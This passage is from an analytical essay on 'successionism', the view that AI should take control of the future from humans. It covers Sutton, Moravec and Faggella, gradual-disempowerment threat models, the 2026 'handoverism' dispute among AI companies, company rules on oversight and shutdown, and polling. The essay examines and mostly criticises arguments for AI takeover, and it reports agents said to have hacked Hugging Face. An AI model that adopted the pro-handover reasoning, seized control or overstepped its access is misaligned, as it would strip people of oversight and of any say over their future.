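The definition also leaves open who may bring viatopia about. In a footnote, MacAskill defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. *Liberalism Forever* describes a small group with good morals that could seize power and create such a society, with a 20% chance of success. If failure would be worthless, the attempt's expected value is 10% of the best outcome's. Liberal institutions would be certain to reach 45% but would never qualify as a viatopia. MacAskill could reply that the threshold only defines a word, and that nobody should give up 45% for 10%. But if the group were certain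 to succeed, its coup would be worth 50%, and the definition would give no reason to object to it.

MacAskill also wants the structures that keep options open to be hard for anyone to overturn. Someone would have to decide which structures to protect. If a later majority concluded after careful reflection that one of them was a mistake, its guardians would have to either give way or overrule the kind of judgement they were there to make possible.

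## Handing the decision to artificial successors

The long reflection and coherent extrapolated volition both base the final decision on human values, however much people might revise them first. Some AI researchers and entrepreneurs think AI should make that decision instead.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early and cheerful advocate of artificial successors. In 1987, he predicted machines so far beyond us that we could be proud to hear them call themselves our descendants (Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected them to work for us for a while and then, like grown children, seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, faded away. He thought little would be lost, because they could remember almost everything about us.

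*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises such views, which it calls successionism, a term it credits to the researcher Andrew Critch. It distinguishes two kinds. Control successionists want AI, rather than people, to steer the future. Experiential successionists think that a universe in which only AIs have experiences, with no people or animals left, could be better than ours. Someone can hold the first view without the second, since people might live long and pleasant lives under machines that make every important decision.

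Supporters of succession often conflate the claims that it will happen, that it would be good, and that someone has the right to bring it about. None of these claims follows from the others. Everyone will die, but that doesn't make death good or give anyone a right to kill. Even if a marriage would be good for both partners, a matchmaker has no right to force it on them.

### Whether AI will take over

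The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, in 2025, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or shared view controls how the world develops, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

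If augmented humans count as successors, the argument allows a future in which our own grandchildren, though greatly changed, are in charge. The first step also describes present politics, which people could alter. A singleton, or a treaty that stopped every superintelligence project, would make that step false, and Sutton gives no reason to rule out either.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the last step. Living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. Language models produce outputs for people and take their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen concludes that the models have no motive to dominate anyone or compete for resources.

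That may be true of a model that only answers questions, but an agent can do damage while pursuing a goal somebody else gave it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If natural selection produced the drives of animals, competition among AIs could produce something similar, at least where people keep and copy the AIs that are best at holding on to resources.

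AI might also take over without any machine wanting power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 10% from taxes on AI companies. A general strike would soon ruin it. If the proportions were reversed, the strike would cost it only a tenth of its revenue, and officials would have much less reason to care whether workers were healthy, educated or content. The AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. Decision-makers who refused to replace people with AI would be outcompeted by those who replaced them.

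This is a better argument than Sutton's for expecting people to lose control, because it describes how that could happen, step by step. But Kulveit and colleagues present this loss of control as a substantial risk and call for research and governance to prevent it, so they evidently don't think it is inevitable.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 on what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share an intuition that this is inevitable but do not agree that it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the consensus. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company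 who did not want permanent rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point".

A belief like this can be partly self-fulfilling. If every company expects its rivals to continue, each has a reason to continue too, and the result may be one that few of them wanted. Teslo told a reporter that some people in San Francisco wish an outside force would stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. People in that position have a coordination problem, like Bostrom's million who let the eudaemonic type disappear, and a government could in principle solve it.

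### Whether it would be good

Sutton told Patel that people should be proud of what they are creating. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. He also asks people to take the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things that can design. Designers understand what they make and can change it quickly, unlike animals and plants, which reproduce without understanding how they work. In a talk at the National University of Singapore (NUS), he called the likely outcome an "unalloyed good", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge*.

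A stage in cosmic history can be new and important without being good. The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs is an example. The point about understanding is also doubtful for current AI systems, because developers train them on huge amounts of data and can't explain most of what results. Patel himself described them as entities we don't fully understand.

Patel's main objection was that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, but we would still be alarmed to learn that future generations would be Nazis. Sutton answered that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. People in Russia in the 1900s also had good reason to want change, but Patel said he would have asked them what kind of change they wanted before supporting it.

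Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, is more selective. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that he thinks the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. His interview with the philosopher Peter Singer, *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, belongs to a series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. He calls his standard potentia. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes it to mean roughly the spark of life, and says Faggella believes we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. A reader of the LessWrong essay understood potentia as the growing complexity of life, in a form that respects human individuality, and thought Faggella was asking what kind of process should dominate the future without assuming that AIs must replace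 us. Potentia is a poor guide to when humans should step aside if sympathetic readers cannot agree on whether it requires them to.

*Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out more concrete criteria for acceptable successors. They should be conscious, distinct individuals who care about art, science and philosophy. Some of these traits might emerge without being designed in, since even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make more of them. Consciousness might not, because according to the post, human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs do not have. If the successors felt nothing, their civilisation would be Bostrom's future of trading modules, with nobody to benefit from it. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness, which is a strong reason not to do anything irreversible on the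 assumption that the successors would be conscious.

The LessWrong essay gives a reason to distrust any such list. In its example, a woman who loves a forest meets a "forest successionist". When asked what she likes about real plants, she mentions their variety, smell and rustling. He offers to build plastic plants with more of all these properties and calls her backward for refusing. The essay suggests that we understand happiness, love and meaning no better than she understands her forest, so a machine that maximised our description of them might destroy what we cared about.

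Several readers were unconvinced. One described a forest with climbable trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and said that almost any real forest could be improved. That seems right, and it shows that the plastic forest fails because it is a bad replacement, which leaves open whether a better one could be good. But he also said he would not want his superforest to replace every forest on Earth, because there is value in variety. An artificial successor that took over everything would eliminate that variety and leave nothing of the old world to compare it with.

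Kulveit has also tried to explain why successionism appeals to people. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that an ideology can relieve this pain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well be part of the explanation, but a comforting belief can be true, and the hope that humans will stay in control is also comforting.

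### Favouring one's own

Some successionists say that preferring humans to AI is mere prejudice. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose recollection Futurism relays, Google's co-founder Larry Page argued at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Sutton told a Wall Street Journal writer that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

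Part of the charge is hard to deny. If an AI could suffer as a person does, its suffering would matter just as much if it ran on silicon, as Shulman and Bostrom's substrate principle implies. But equal status would entitle the AI to decent treatment and perhaps a place in society, not to take everyone else's place. A successionist therefore has to say that AIs would matter more than we do because they were cleverer or capable of deeper experience. The same reasoning would allow gifted people to replace ordinary ones, which hardly any successionist would accept.

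Bernard Williams defended partiality more directly in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens coming to Earth and concluding, after careful argument, that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought the appropriate question at that point would be "Which side are you on?" Being human is a reason for us to side with humans, just as being someone's mother is a reason to care about that person, and neither reason depends on proving that one's own side is superior.

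Racists might defend favoring their own race in the same way. Williams replied that racists usually offer reasons that fail on inspection, such as false beliefs about intelligence, whereas people need no further belief about humans to care about them. This reply is not fully satisfying, since a racist could drop the false beliefs and keep the loyalty. Asking what partiality permits is more helpful. A mother may spend her evenings with her own child instead of a stranger's, but she may not take the other child's medicine. Likewise, people may decline to hand the world over to AI, but this does not entitle them to torment any AI that can suffer.

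The LessWrong essay calls for "a certain territoriality", in which people may protect themselves and their lineage without having to prove that they are the best use of the universe. One reader objected that AI companies and the AIs themselves could then pursue their own goals too, which would amount to "might makes right". This objection works against unlimited territoriality, but it is much weaker if no one may favor their own side by taking or giving away what belongs to others, because control of the world doesn't belong to any company.

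Another reader felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs living then. When someone asked whether he would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot, he said he did not plan to have children and preferred to work on robots. Partiality permits people to favour humanity but may not oblige them to, so he does nothing wrong by spending his life this way.

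Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who oppose AI successors hope to merge with machines or upload their minds, and want these transformed people to replace our biological species. Someone who dislikes that prospect might see little difference between transformed people and AI successors, though the transformed people would begin with human memories and attachments.

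### What consent would require

Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. Parents should let their children grow up, and they may leave a daughter their own house, but they may not leave her the neighbours' house or make her mayor. Whoever builds a successor to humanity is limited in the same way, because most of what the successor would control belongs to other people.

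Sutton accepts something close to this. He told Patel that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) also opposed centralised control based on fear and preferred decentralised cooperation. He directs these remarks at people who want to control AI, but they apply equally to anyone who creates a superintelligence that everybody else will have to live under.

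For consent to justify the handover, living people would have to know what they were agreeing to, including which system would rule, what powers it would have and what would happen to those who disliked the result. They would also have to be free to refuse. If people accepted because they had lost their jobs and only the AI could feed them, their agreement would do little to justify the handover.

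Each person would probably have to agree as well. If 99% of eight billion people said yes, 80 million would have said no. A majority may overrule a minority about taxes or speed limits, but the minority can try to win the next vote. A permanent handover would take that chance away. A successor might avoid this problem by ruling only those who had accepted it and leaving everyone else a secure territory, but then it could not rule the whole world.

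Consent would also need to be revocable, because people alive today can't agree on behalf of their great-grandchildren. But revocable consent may be incompatible with control succession, because an AI that people can dismiss still answers to them, however much they have delegated to it.

Handing over decisions in small voluntary steps does not solve the problem, because people would consent to particular services without being asked about their combined effect. A family may choose an AI doctor, a firm an AI manager and a city an AI planner, all for good reasons. One LessWrong reader notes that people could gradually lose all influence this way without anyone violating their property rights.

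Experiential succession could more easily be voluntary. The same reader imagines someone who has known a future AI for years, finds it compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and prefers to leave it as a descendant instead of having children. If everyone freely made this choice, humanity would end. Most people would presumably think this a terrible loss, but it would be hard to say who had exceeded their rights.

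The best case for a handover assumes an AI that could not go wrong. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, an essay against the idea, Zhou (2026) reports the blogger Scott Alexander's view that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, we should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Given those assumptions, the results would be excellent. But Estlund's point that knowing best does not make someone the boss applies to a godlike AI as well as to experts. Someone would also have to judge that the AI was benevolent and make the request, and that person would be deciding for everyone.

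### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies quarrelled publicly over this question in November 2026. Critics had started to call support for a transfer of control to AI "handoverism". On 18 November, Ball published his lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. On 22 November, The Straits Times reports, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither Wang nor Altman named a company.

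On 25 November, Mills (2026) linked their remarks to Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, in the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, she reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also mentioned an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

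The unnamed sources' claims were about Amodei's staff. Amodei himself said in a February interview with The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. Mills makes clear that he was talking about research, where an AI might replace a professor supervising graduate students, but The Straits Times omits this context.

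Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, but had mixed views about letting it carry out tasks such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

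The report and Amodei's denial do not directly contradict each other, because the report's main claim was about what some employees believe and he was speaking for himself. Altman seems to hold a similar view. Castro notes that at a conference that month Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

A self-driving car is clearly doing a task rather than governing, but the distinction is much less clear for an AI that sets interest rates, awards benefits or chooses which research to fund. Mills points out that Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans. Amodei suggested that their judgements could derive from human values. Even if they did, the systems would be deciding who gets what, which is one of the main things governments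 do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's denial that he supports a handover matches his earlier public statements, but argues that every plan he knows of either leads to a handover or is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use monitoring and well-behaved AIs to keep dangerous ones in check. This would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak does not know a good way to set one. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

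### Companies that choose an AI's values

While they argue about the future, developers already decide how widely used AI systems should behave, and several have published documents setting this out.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may object openly or decline a task, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In judging legitimacy, Claude is to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic urges extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that people could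 not take back, and hopes to avoid such decisions for now.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, which are faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI says in *Built for broad benefit* that it does not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals.

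Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026. According to the magazine THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training.

All three companies want people to stay in control, but that goal doesn't specify which people. A perfectly obedient AI would help a general carry out a coup as readily as it would help a parliament resist one. Anthropic's test of legitimacy addresses this problem, but it relies on Claude's judgement about what is legitimate. A model that may refuse orders it considers illegitimate is also, in that respect, less under human control.

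Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an old remark by Altman that if he were not involved in building AI, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. One answer, given in Anthropic's constitution, is that the company has the final say over Claude's oversight because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because of any special wisdom. This is a reasonable basis for correcting a product, but it weakens as the product gains influence over people who never agreed to use it. Customers can switch to a competitor, but they can only choose among the values that a few companies offer, and people who do not use AI do not have even that choice.

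The choice may also pass gradually to the systems themselves. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version directly accelerates the development of the next. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously, though he did not say how much autonomy should be allowed. If today's models help shape the values of later ones, the later models' approval of those values will be poor evidence that they were well chosen.

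Governments have some say in the values of AI models. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them choose their models' values. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go much further, requiring services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A government's involvement doesn't by itself make the choice of values legitimate, and a liberal who objects to an official religion will have similar doubts about a chatbot with officially approved values.

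Ordinary people have occasionally helped choose the principles an AI is trained on. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the results. But a company that consults the public this way still decides whom to ask, what to ask and whether to use the answers.

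### What Americans want

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In the same poll, 72% opposed legal rights for AI, and 58% said they would push a button that would stop AI from advancing.

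These percentages are less precise than they look. Few people have thought much about superintelligence, and their views could change with the wording of the question or with experience of better systems. The poll also leaves out the roughly 96% of humanity who live outside the United States. Teslo says she doesn't know the solution, but she argues that it would be unfair to impose something so momentous on people who had no say in it.

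A poll could not authorise a handover even if the results were reversed, because answering a pollster is not agreeing to be ruled. But it is relevant to the claim that people would consent if asked. Among these respondents, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, so their objection comes before any question of how such agents should behave or who should control them.
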